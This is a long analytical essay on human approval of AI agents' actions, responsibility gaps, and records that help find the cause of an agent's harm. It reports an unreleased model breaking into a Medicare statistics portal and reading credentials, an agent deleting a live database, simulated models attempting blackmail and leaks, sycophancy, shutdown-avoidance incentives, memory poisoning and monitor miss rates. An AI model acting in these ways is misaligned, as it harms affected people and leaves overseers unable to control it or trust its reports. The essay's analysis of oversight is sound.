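Neither figure shows that users were careless. Most requests are probably routine, such as running a test or saving a file, and deserve approval. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests, which is more than real users do. Someone who approved every request without reading it would approve 100%, so the approval rate alone can't distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

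*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study of code reviews that has the same difficulty. Across more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as people used the agents for longer, and reviewers' comments on specific lines fell by 22%. This could be habituation, but reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code had improved.

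Asking users for approval less often can reduce fatigue. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox that let the agent work freely inside the project folder but denied it network access by default. The remaining prompts are also more likely to deserve attention, because much of the routine work no longer needs approval.

Users turn to full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* puts the rate at roughly 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's research, attributes the increase to growing trust. It also cautions that Claude Code asks about every action by default, so some users may just be eventually changing a default setting they never wanted.

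Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they watch the overall direction and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase may come from users who have switched off approval prompts and so have to interrupt an action they could otherwise have refused. Anthropic also warns that this supervision requires technical knowledge and attention, and will probably work less well when several agents run at once.

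### Dangerous commands among the routine ones

A direct test of reviewers has to include requests they should refuse, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports such a test. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

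Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* reports that the testers refused just six commands that the classifier had let through. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Fatigue explains only part of why testers missed dangerous commands. They caught about 5% after more than 50 prompts, but even early in a session they caught only about 17%. Cutting the number of prompts should help, but these figures give little reason to expect that it would make people good at reviewing them.

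The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone responsible for a live database. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Anthropic also ran the study while deciding whether to make auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is so large that some of it would probably remain in a fairer test.

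Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the monitoring missed.

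One advantage the classifier has over a person at a prompt is that it can check the context of an action. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a case in which Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to post it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the upload because the site was public. A person could also have found this out, but would have had to stop and look.

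The classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands. Even after improvements, it also missed 7% of simulated attacks in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic still recommends human review before high-risk changes, such as modifying a production system. People are therefore left with the most consequential decisions, and the experiment suggests they might not make them well in the middle of a busy session. Someone who sets aside time to check one important change might do much better, but the study didn't test that.

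### Six possible actions, or one

Approval is also supposed to keep someone responsible for what happens. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people still feel responsible when software has narrowed their choices.

The 274 participants each watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the participant's group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The participant then had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. In the final video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash.

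Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They rated the AI system's and its developer's responsibility in the same way, and also how far they had caused the crash and could have foreseen it.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than any other group, and felt they had less causal influence and less knowledge of the situation. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so participants kept their sense of responsibility as long as they had some real choice.

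Their views of the developer didn't differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants held the AI system, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

Narrowing the choice to one action was also the only restriction that improved decisions. In the first nine videos, the AI always kept the correct action available, so people with a single option could hardly choose wrongly. Those with two options did no better than those with six. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether a person should be required at all if safety improves only when that person has nothing left to decide.

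A permission prompt resembles the one-action condition, because the user can accept or refuse a single proposal. But refusing an agent's command usually leaves everything as it was, while rejecting every action left the drone in trouble, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Because refusal is more useful to users of agents, they may feel more responsible than the participants did. The experiment also measured only what people felt, in a simulation where no one could get hurt.

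### How much of the outcome the approver determines

People can feel responsible for an outcome they barely influenced. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure the influence itself. They use *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a result, measured in bits:

H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. Human causal responsibility is then

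Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

where *Z* is what the whole system does and *Y* is everything the automation contributed, including its recommendation. H(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once *Y* is known. In the model, only the person can be the source of that remaining uncertainty, so the ratio gives the person's share.

Suppose software recommends paying half of a company's invoices and holding the other half, and a manager makes the final decision on each. If she accepts every recommendation, half the invoices get paid, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. But anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the outcome, so H(*Z* | *Y*) is 0:

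Resp(*Z*) = 0 / 1 = 0

If she also pays half the invoices but decides independently of the recommendations, knowing the recommendation reveals nothing about the outcome. H(*Z* | *Y*) is then 1 bit:

Resp(*Z*) = 1 / 1 = 1

If she follows 90% of the recommendations of each kind, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and she scores 0.47. If she follows 97%, she scores about 0.19.

The measure shows influence, not good judgement, so a manager who tossed a coin for each invoice would also score 1. If the software recommended paying every invoice and she always agreed, the outcome would never vary and the formula would give 0/0. A score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't establish how much she contributed to one disastrous payment. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model assumes stable conditions and leaves out the effects of time.

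In the main example, a weapon system classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and a human operator makes the final decision. The operator is assumed to be rational, to know how good the system is and to have some separate information. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, because a rational operator defers to a much better judge even when free to overrule it every time.

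Deferring to a system makes less sense when it weights mistakes differently from its operator. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, an operator working with a far superior system had under 10% of the responsibility when both weighted mistakes the same way, but 40–50% when their weightings were very different.

People behave roughly as the model predicts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants did a classification task with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the participants' measured influence and how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task, who relied too little on a much better system and so had more influence than was good for the results.

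A low score may therefore reflect an approver who had nothing to add rather than a lazy one. A finance manager can improve on a good payment system if she knows that a supplier closed last month and the system has no record of it. If she sees only the system's summary of the invoice, she has no basis for disagreeing.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for what can happen to such a person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator in an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

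According to Douer and Meyer, designers often keep a person in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even when that person couldn't deal with them. The operator then has a formal duty to prevent harm but little causal influence over it, and may still be held fully responsible in law. Sometimes the operator has little influence because they lack authority, as when they must answer for a process they have no right to stop. In other cases they have the authority but no independent information to base a decision on.

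Some official policies may encourage this. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, he concluded that such oversight mainly creates compliance on paper and shifts blame to whoever clicked "confirm".

The idea doesn't excuse every approver. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 people approved a command that was clearly dangerous. If the command had been real, some blame would be fair, because each of them had the information and the power to stop it. But whoever chose to show them that command after 50 routine prompts could also have foreseen the result, especially once these figures were public. An approver who sees only a reassuring summary has a much better excuse.

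### Deciding the limits beforehand

If people review individual actions badly, they might do better to decide in advance what the agent may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approved each reply, the agent would save her very little time.

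Even if the research leader reviews each reply, she might miss a pattern across them. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each with good reason, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they receive most of the refusals. The research leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would object to this pattern, although she might have approved every refusal.

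*Anticipatory oversight* means she sets out in advance what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider in unclear cases, and when it must leave a decision to her. She might write that students take priority over journalists, and that the agent must ask before declining the same student twice. She later reviews what the agent did across many actions and revises these instructions. She still makes decisions while the agent is running, but only in the cases she reserved for herself in advance.

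This also changes what she has to answer for. On Baum and colleagues' account, if the agent causes a kind of harm that her role required her to guard against, she owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She may be able to justify or excuse what happened, and owing an explanation doesn't by itself make her blameworthy. Unlike someone in a moral crumple zone, she answers for limits she set herself. This is no longer true if her employer wrote the limits and she only signed them. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that outside rules will partly determine what a person in her position can write.

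Baum and colleagues also take seriously the objection that written limits and scheduled inspections could create an illusion of control. An organisation might produce all the documents while nobody reads the agent's records. Their scheme requires records that a person can realistically read, changes that take effect quickly, and a person with enough time to do the work. They would postpone high-risk uses of agents where developers can't yet meet the technical conditions.

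Their case is philosophical, and they leave later research to find out how people write such limits and how many records it takes before inspectors stop paying attention. The narrower claim that enforced limits reduce the need for approvals has better evidence. Anthropic's sandbox removed most permission prompts, and in the refund test described earlier, no refund above the limit went through once software enforced the limit. Neither result shows that a person can put something like a duty to students into words that an agent will follow.

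### Reviewing plans and staying in practice

The main evidence for plan-level review is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic also says that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

This shows that users read plans and have opinions about them, which is an improvement on clicking through prompts. It doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous plan, since they might reject one for using the wrong programming library or doing more than they asked. Neither the 93% approval rate nor the 39% rejection rate establishes how carefully users check for danger. The next experiment should plant a harmful step in a plan and count how many people notice.

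Plans also go out of date, as the expense agent's did when it ran into the hotel cap. It would be sensible for the agent to ask for approval again when it makes a significant change to the plan, but something then has to judge which changes are significant.

Even a well-timed request needs an approver who can still do the job. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle the rare failures while depriving them of the practice they need to do so. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people relying on an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people working without an aid missed 3%. The article also mentions the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people after the autopilot disengaged and the pilots, who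 had little practice flying manually, responded wrongly. That was a single accident with several causes, so it illustrates Bainbridge's argument more than it tests it.

These findings show that people can become worse at a task when a machine does it for them, but not how much of the lost skill practice would restore. Practice may not help much with attention. In experiments from 1948 to 1950, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals became markedly worse at detecting them within half an hour. An approver who knows what a dangerous command looks like may still miss one when it is the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

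Employers could check how well their approvers are doing by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that ought to be refused, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many people refuse it. If hardly anyone does, the employer shouldn't rely on those approvals to prevent harm, or treat an approval as a good reason to blame the person who gave it.

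## Arguments for keeping authority with accountable people, and the objections

If people often miss an agent's dangerous actions, there must be another reason to keep people in authority over it. Four arguments are common: only people, not agents, can answer for harm; without a responsible person, victims have nobody to turn to; nobody can yet verify a model's goals; and some decisions must be made by someone whom those affected can challenge. These arguments support different kinds of human authority, and most of them don't justify requiring a person to approve every action.

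### The Medicare hearing

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

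The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI learnt of it in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. On 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when he was asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said staff had been thinking of the breach as "a technical situation". He said the company would now notify those affected without waiting to fully understand an incident. It also monitors training in real time, and an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

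The hearing illustrates the argument from answerability:

1. People whom an agent harms are entitled to an explanation, to changes that prevent a repeat and, in serious cases, to compensation or the punishment of someone at fault.
2. Only people and organisations can provide these.
3. It is fair to demand them only from someone who had authority over what the agent could do.
4. So people or organisations that can answer for an agent should keep authority over it.

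Kwon could give reasons for the delay, accept criticism and commit the company to new procedures. The model, which had no part in the delay, could have done none of this. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) compares an agent with a colleague who signs off on a change. Investigators can question the colleague, who can testify and face sanctions. An agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for it. Colleagues also tend to say when they are unsure, while a model sounds much the same whether or not it has good grounds.

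One objection is that agents, like people, can explain their actions. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database produced a kind of confession, which Live Science used in its headline. But *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) points out that a model generates such an account by the same statistical process that produced the action, so the account isn't independent evidence about the action. The paper recommends that investigators rely on records the infrastructure captures at the time.

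A more serious objection is that premise 2 may not stay true. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) borrows three conditions for moral responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. Dai argues that AI systems fall short, largely because a system that can judge one action to be better may still be unable to take it. This argument was more convincing in 2024, when the systems under discussion mostly produced text. The model in the Medicare portal could presumably have stopped and reported that it couldn't find the figures, but it is harder to say whether it could judge that it ought to stop.

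The practical side of premise 2 is more secure for now, because a model owns nothing it could use to compensate anyone and no court can summon it. But both facts depend on current law, which some scholars want to change.

Even if all the premises hold, they don't show that a person must approve each command an agent runs. Nobody at OpenAI approved the commands the model ran, yet the committee reasonably expected the company to answer for them. OpenAI had authority over what its training environment could connect to, who was watching, and when to tell the Australian government. The changes Kwon promised all concern those matters, and none requires a person to approve each command.

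It was also an easy case, because OpenAI had built the model, was running it and had set up the task. If several companies had been involved, each could have blamed another. Even so, OpenAI did not fully answer for the agent. Chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear, and the company had decided for itself how long to wait before telling anyone. Kwon said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. That would help, because an organisation that can answer for an agent may not do so until someone can force it to.

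### Harm with nobody to blame

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe how people usually assign responsibility for machines. If a car crashes because the manufacturer fitted the brakes badly, the manufacturer may be at fault. If the car worked as specified, the driver is responsible. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this approach fails for machines that learn:

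1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. When a machine learns from experience, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So for some of the harm such machines do, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up these machines or live with a responsibility gap. Others have concluded, more practically, that if the gap comes from a loss of control, people should keep enough control that someone can fairly be held responsible.

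The second premise needs some adjustment for language models. Lasser-Chere and colleagues note that a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so strictly speaking it isn't learning. Its behaviour is still hard to predict because it depends on the input it receives during a task. Matthias's argument therefore still holds, though for a different reason from the one he gave.

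In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps. The right-hand column applies them to the Medicare portal.

| Gap | What is missing | The Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who meets the conditions for blame or punishment | Nobody chose the break-in, so blame depends on whether OpenAI was careless about what the model could reach |
| Moral accountability | Someone who understands what the system did well enough to explain it to others | Engineers may be unable to say why the model took those steps |
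| Public accountability | An official or organisation that can justify a decision to citizens | Fairly small, since a committee questioned an executive in public |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | Staff treated the breach as a technical matter and didn't go to ministers |

The division matters because the gaps need different remedies. Punishing an engineer would not help a company where nobody knows who is responsible for reporting a breach. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) recommends assigning accountability to particular roles in advance. Longo warns that blame otherwise tends to fall on the nearest operator, who becomes the moral crumple zone described earlier.

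Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson, for example, argued in 2015 that whether one opens depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on the technology. A related reply is that somebody always chose to deploy the system. A person who throws stones off a bridge without looking can't plead that they didn't know who was underneath. A company that releases a system it knows to be unpredictable has likewise chosen the risk, even if it couldn't foresee the particular accident.

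This argument is convincing for a careless company but less so for a careful one. Suppose a hospital tests an agent thorougly and limits what it can reach, but the agent still fails in a way no expert would have expected. It is fair to ask the hospital to explain the failure and compensate the patient, but the hospital has done nothing to deserve blame. That leaves a culpability gap, though perhaps not a very troubling one, since ordinary accidents are often nobody's fault either.

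Experience also changes what counts as careful. Since OpenAI's models broke into third-party systems during tests in July 2026, no large developer can call such a break-in unforeseeable. The Medicare access happened a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI has a slightly better excuse for it than it would have for a repeat.

### Saying that an agent "decides"

Lasser-Chere and colleagues think ordinary vocabulary can help create a gap in accountability. Words such as "decides", "learns" and "values" developed to describe beings with a continuous life and a stake in what happens to them. They argue that when a regulation treats an agent as something that decides or understands, accountability moves onto "a non-existent subject". They describe this as the reverse of the moral crumple zone, because the system takes the blame and so no person does.

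They recommend replacing the term "decision" with "output selection", and want every output selection to be traceable to a named person. One of their examples is the EU's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative" techniques. They say this wording directs enforcement towards what the system intended and away from the people who configured it. They acknowledge that the prohibition can apply even if the provider or deployer didn't intend any harm, which weakens the example.

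Their argument is conceptual, and they don't claim to have shown that different words would have led to different engineering. Two of the three work at Redpanda, whose agent infrastructure they cite as a way to enforce their recommendations. The Medicare case gives some reason to doubt the stronger version of the claim. Press reports called the agent "rogue", which suggests a wayward employee, but Australia's prime minister and Parliament still pursued OpenAI. The words may do more damage inside an organisation, where an inquiry can end at "the agent decided" before anyone asks who gave the agent its credentials.

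Replacing "decides" with "output selection" also loses information, because "output selection" applies equally to choosing a venue and choosing a comma. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) considers an agent that plans a poetry reading. The agent settles on a venue, a guest list and a way around scheduling conflicts, none of which any person had considered, and the simplest description is that the AI decided. A better safeguard is to keep "decides" and deny that the AI's decision excuses anyone. People say that a dog chose to run into the road, but they don't take this to settle whether its owner should have used a lead.

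### Goals that nobody can check

A different argument concerns harm that hasn't happened yet:

1. Nobody can yet reliably check what goals a model has.
2. A model with the wrong goals could do serious harm and might resist correction.
3. If people can stop and correct the model, they can limit that harm, at a fairly low cost if its goals turn out to be good.
4. So people should keep that power at least until they can verify the model's goals.

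Arbel and colleagues explain why premise 1 is true of current systems. A company rewards a model for good answers and penalises bad ones, hoping that the model will generalise as intended. It may not, just as a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may still think the bedroom is fine. The company also trains the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which rewards it for persisting until it succeeds. In use, the model combines what it learned in training with the company's instructions, the user's request and whatever it finds along the way, and no human fully controls or observes the result.

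There is evidence that this can go wrong. One version of ChatGPT learned to please users to the point of encouraging dangerous ideas. In simulations designed to create conflicts between goals, leading models sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information. Those scenarios were artificial, so they don't show how often models would do this in actual use. The Medicare access did happen, and training that rewards persistence is one possible but unconfirmed explanation.

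Almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to avoid being switched off or having its goals changed, so Premise 2 doesn't require a model to want to survive for its own sake. Arbel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This incentive is a good reason to keep the off switch and the credentials in infrastructure that the model can't reach.

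A simple calculation shows how much the argument supports. Let *p* be the probability that the model has harmful goals, *H* the harm that people would prevent by being able to correct it, and *c* the cost of keeping that power if the goals are fine. Keeping it is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*H* + *c*)

As an invented example, if *H* is £10 million and *c*, the cost of some monitoring and an occasional needless shutdown, is £50,000, the threshold is about 0.5%. Anyone less than 99.5% sure of the model's goals should then keep the power to stop it.

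Requiring approval for every action gives a very different result. Suppose the approvals cost £2 million in lost time and prevent only 14% of the harm, roughly the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. *H* falls to £1.4 million and the threshold rises to about 59%. Anyone with that much doubt about a model shouldn't be using it. Uncertainty about an agent's goals is therefore a strong reason to keep the power to stop and correct it, but only a weak reason to have a person approve everything it does.

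The calculation leaves out the possibility that the people with authority are dishonest or mistaken. A fraudster could use the power of correction to remove a model's ethical constraints, and a well-meaning manager could change a model that was right. Designers can reduce this risk by separating the power to stop an agent from the power to redirect it. A thief who can rewrite a payment agent's instructions can empty the account, while one who can only switch it off can only disrupt payments. Any one of several people could be allowed to stop the agent, while changing its goals would require two of them to agree. Stopping an agent can also be dangerous, for example if it controls a hospital's medicine supply, so some systems would need a safe fallback instead of an off switch.

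This argument for keeping the power to correct a model would weaken if researchers found a reliable way to verify the model's goals. The argument from answerability would still hold, because people would still have to answer for what the model did.

### Decisions that need an author

Some decisions settle a conflict between people, or impose a burden on someone who never agreed to it. A correct result may not be enough for the person who loses. The argument from legitimacy is:

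1. People can reasonably be expected to accept such a decision only if they can ask for reasons and challenge whoever made it.
2. Nobody can vote an agent out, remove it for misconduct or shame it into reconsidering.
3. So these decisions need a human author, or an institution that people can hold to account.

Dai reaches a similar view by treating an AI system as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims decide what it will do. On this view, it is more useful to ask who made those choices and whether they had the right to than to ask whether the system behaves like a good person.

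The drone swarms Longo describes can find casualties faster than people can and help responders decide whom to reach first. But if rescue comes to depend on being visible to the system, the response will leave out people whose needs are hard to measure. People trapped in a building can't contest the score the system gives them at the time, so both before and after the disaster, somebody has to be open to challenge about how the system ranks people.

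An obvious objection is that people are worse judges than this argument assumes. They take bribes, favour friends and get tired. Leibo and colleagues note that many people see AI systems as more competent and less biased than humans. Albania's government says it has appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement to help fight corruption. An AI could also settle business disputes more cheaply and quickly where the parties can't agree on an impartial human. But Leibo and colleagues add that AI systems have biases of their own, and that a judge's legitimacy depends on being bound by law, open to appeal and answerable for misconduct. An AI arbiter has none of these checks unless someone builds them.

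Some arrangements could largely satisfy both sides. Suppose software scores the bids for a road contract under criteria that a human minister publishes and defends in parliament, and a losing bidder can appeal to a court. Officials have less opportunity to take bribes because they don't score the bids, but the bidder still has people to challenge. The arrangement is legitimate because people write the rules and hear the appeal.

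A few decisions may need a person to make them directly. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, a personal contribution to a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle my inbox for the week". The agent replies to an urgent message and commits the user to a meeting, a payment or a public position. The user authorised the agent but did not make that decision. Valente proposes judging actions by whether anyone can undo them, how serious they are, how much they express who the person is, and whether there is time for review. Agents would not be allowed to take some actions even with the user's consent, including ending an important relationship, making an irreversible medical decision and entering a binding contract.

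The case is strongest for relationships, because a letter ending a marriage means something different if the sender never chose to send it. It is weakest for contracts. Every online purchase is a contract, so a literal ban would rule out the agent that books a flight to Tokyo for under $1,500. People also let lawyers and relatives sign for them under a power of attorney, and it isn't clear why a competent adult should be able to delegate to a relative but never to software. Valente also recognises the opposite danger, approval fatigue.

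### Principals who are dead, broke or dishonest

All four arguments assume that every agent has a person or organisation behind it worth holding to account. Arbel and colleagues doubt this, because the principal may be dead, abroad, untraceable or unable to pay, or may have sent the agent out to commit fraud. In their opening story, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. Copies of several companies' models work on it together, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one was responsible or who it was acting for.

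They argue that holding the principal liable may not be enough, even if the principal is solvent and honest. If the law could punish only Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage, it would give the employee no reason to hold back. Wal-Mart usually couldn't have known about the plan, whereas the employee knew and could have prevented the rampage by not carrying it out. AI agents also do things their principals can't foresee, so the law should give the agents themselves a reason to behave.

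To deter an AI agent by punishing it, the law has to know which agent to penalise. Arbel and colleagues give the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. When agents can copy themselves and merge, it is hard even to count them. Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and would act only through a digital certificate. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the AIs running an A-corp would share its certificate only with agents whose goals matched their own. A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of resources. Those that remained would be stable and have something to lose, and a court could fine them.

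The Wal-Mart comparison depends on the agent responding to penalties as the employee would. Arbel and colleagues claim only that a system pursuing a goal will avoid whatever obstructs that goal, not that an AI feels fear. In their interactive simulation, language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. That is some evidence, but it falls well short of showing that penalties would deter a model during a real task. A model with one research question and no assets, like the one in the Medicare portal, would have little to lose from a fine. Competition among A-corps would also take time to remove the bad ones, which could do harm in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might withdraw all of an A-corp's money, leaving nothing for a court to take.

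The proposal still requires every A-corp to have an identifiable human owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

Leibo and colleagues want a remedy for agents with no identifiable owner. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Requiring every agent to have a registered owner wouldn't fully solve the problem, because owners die, hide behind shell companies, or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent did.

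Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. Under it, a court can arrest a ship and, if the owner doesn't appear to defend it, sell the ship to pay the claimants. The law treats the ship as a defendant because it is in port and its owner may not be, not because anyone thinks it is conscious. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could face sanctions without having a vote. A court might seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

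Limited personhood suits ships better than software. A ship is valuable and there is only one of it, so its owner usually wants it back after it is seized. An agent may have $200 in its account and a hundred copies elsewhere. Lawmakers could require a deposit before an agent starts work, but a principal would have to pay it. A company could also abuse the arrangement by setting up agents with almost no money to take the blame for its riskiest business. Limited personhood therefore makes most sense as a last resort, when a search for the owner has failed. Victims would be worse off if it replaced the liability of a principal who could be found.

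### Deciding, setting limits and answering

People in this debate often conflate three conclusions: that people should make each decision, that people should set the limits, and that people should answer for the result. Any of them can be true without the others. A clerk who approves refunds makes each decision, but her manager set the limits and her employer pays for the mistakes. An aviation authority that caps how high drones may fly sets a limit without choosing any flight or answering for a crash. OpenAI also answered for commands that nobody at the company had chosen.

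The case for having people make each decision is the weakest. Legitimacy is a reason for people to make a small number of personal or irreversible choices, but for most others they are too slow, and often too inattentive, for their approval to add much. The case for having people set the agent's limits is much better. It follows from uncertainty about a model's goals, and people don't need to be as fast as the agent because they can set the limits beforehand. Malicious principals are a real difficulty for this second case, and a good reason for someone else to limit what principals may authorise.

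Of the three claims, the hardest to dispute is that people should answer for the result. It would hold even if an agent had better judgement than all its users, because anyone harmed by its failures would still need an explanation and compensation. A-corps and limited personhood would give those victims an additional defendant, which matters most when no person can be found. It may be sensible for a company to stop asking an employee to approve each action, but the company remains just as accountable for the results.

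## Finding which part caused a harmful action

A company that has to answer for an agent's harm must first find out what caused it. If the agent deleted a database, the model may have proposed a bad action, the harness may have given the model the wrong information, or a person may have left a powerful access token where the agent could use it. Each cause calls for a different repair, and investigators can tell them apart only from records that someone arranged beforehand to keep.

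### What to record

Six records follow an action from the model's proposal to its effect. The table applies them to the deletion of PocketOS's database.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | In the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Everything the model had in front of it when it chose | Whether the company's written safety rules were still in the text the model received |
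| Proposal | The exact action the model requested | A command to delete a storage volume |
| Policy result | Which rule the infrastructure applied, and the outcome | No check stopped the command |
| Approver | Who agreed, and what the screen showed them | Nobody had asked for the deletion |
| Credentials | Which token the agent used and what it allowed | A token with access to the whole account |
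| Effect | What changed outside the agent | The live data disappeared, along with the backups on the same volume |

The context is long and easy to leave out, but it can show which part was at fault. The same delete command could result from the harness cutting the safety rules from a long session to save space, or from the model ignoring rules that were still in its context. The fault would lie in the harness in the first case and at least partly in the model in the second.

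In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing context matters when looking for the step where failure became inevitable. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded every step's full input and output, the tool logs, and the system's design. A language model that could search all these records found the step in about 30% of runs. Without the inputs and the system's design, it found the step in about 17%.

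The record of the effect should come from the system that changed, because a conversation can look the same whether or not the agent did the job. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated customer-service agents and judged each run by the final state of the database. A language model judging the same runs from their transcripts was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones. That model, Mistral-24B, was fairly small, but the paper cites another study that tried five judge models with five sets of instructions, and no combination did much better than chance.

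Some causes also occur long before the harmful action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Someone with only the later session's log would see a strange action with no apparent source.

### Evidence from outside the model

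Unlike the PocketOS agent's "confession", logs that the infrastructure writes as events happen don't depend on what the model reports. They lose this advantage if the agent can alter them.

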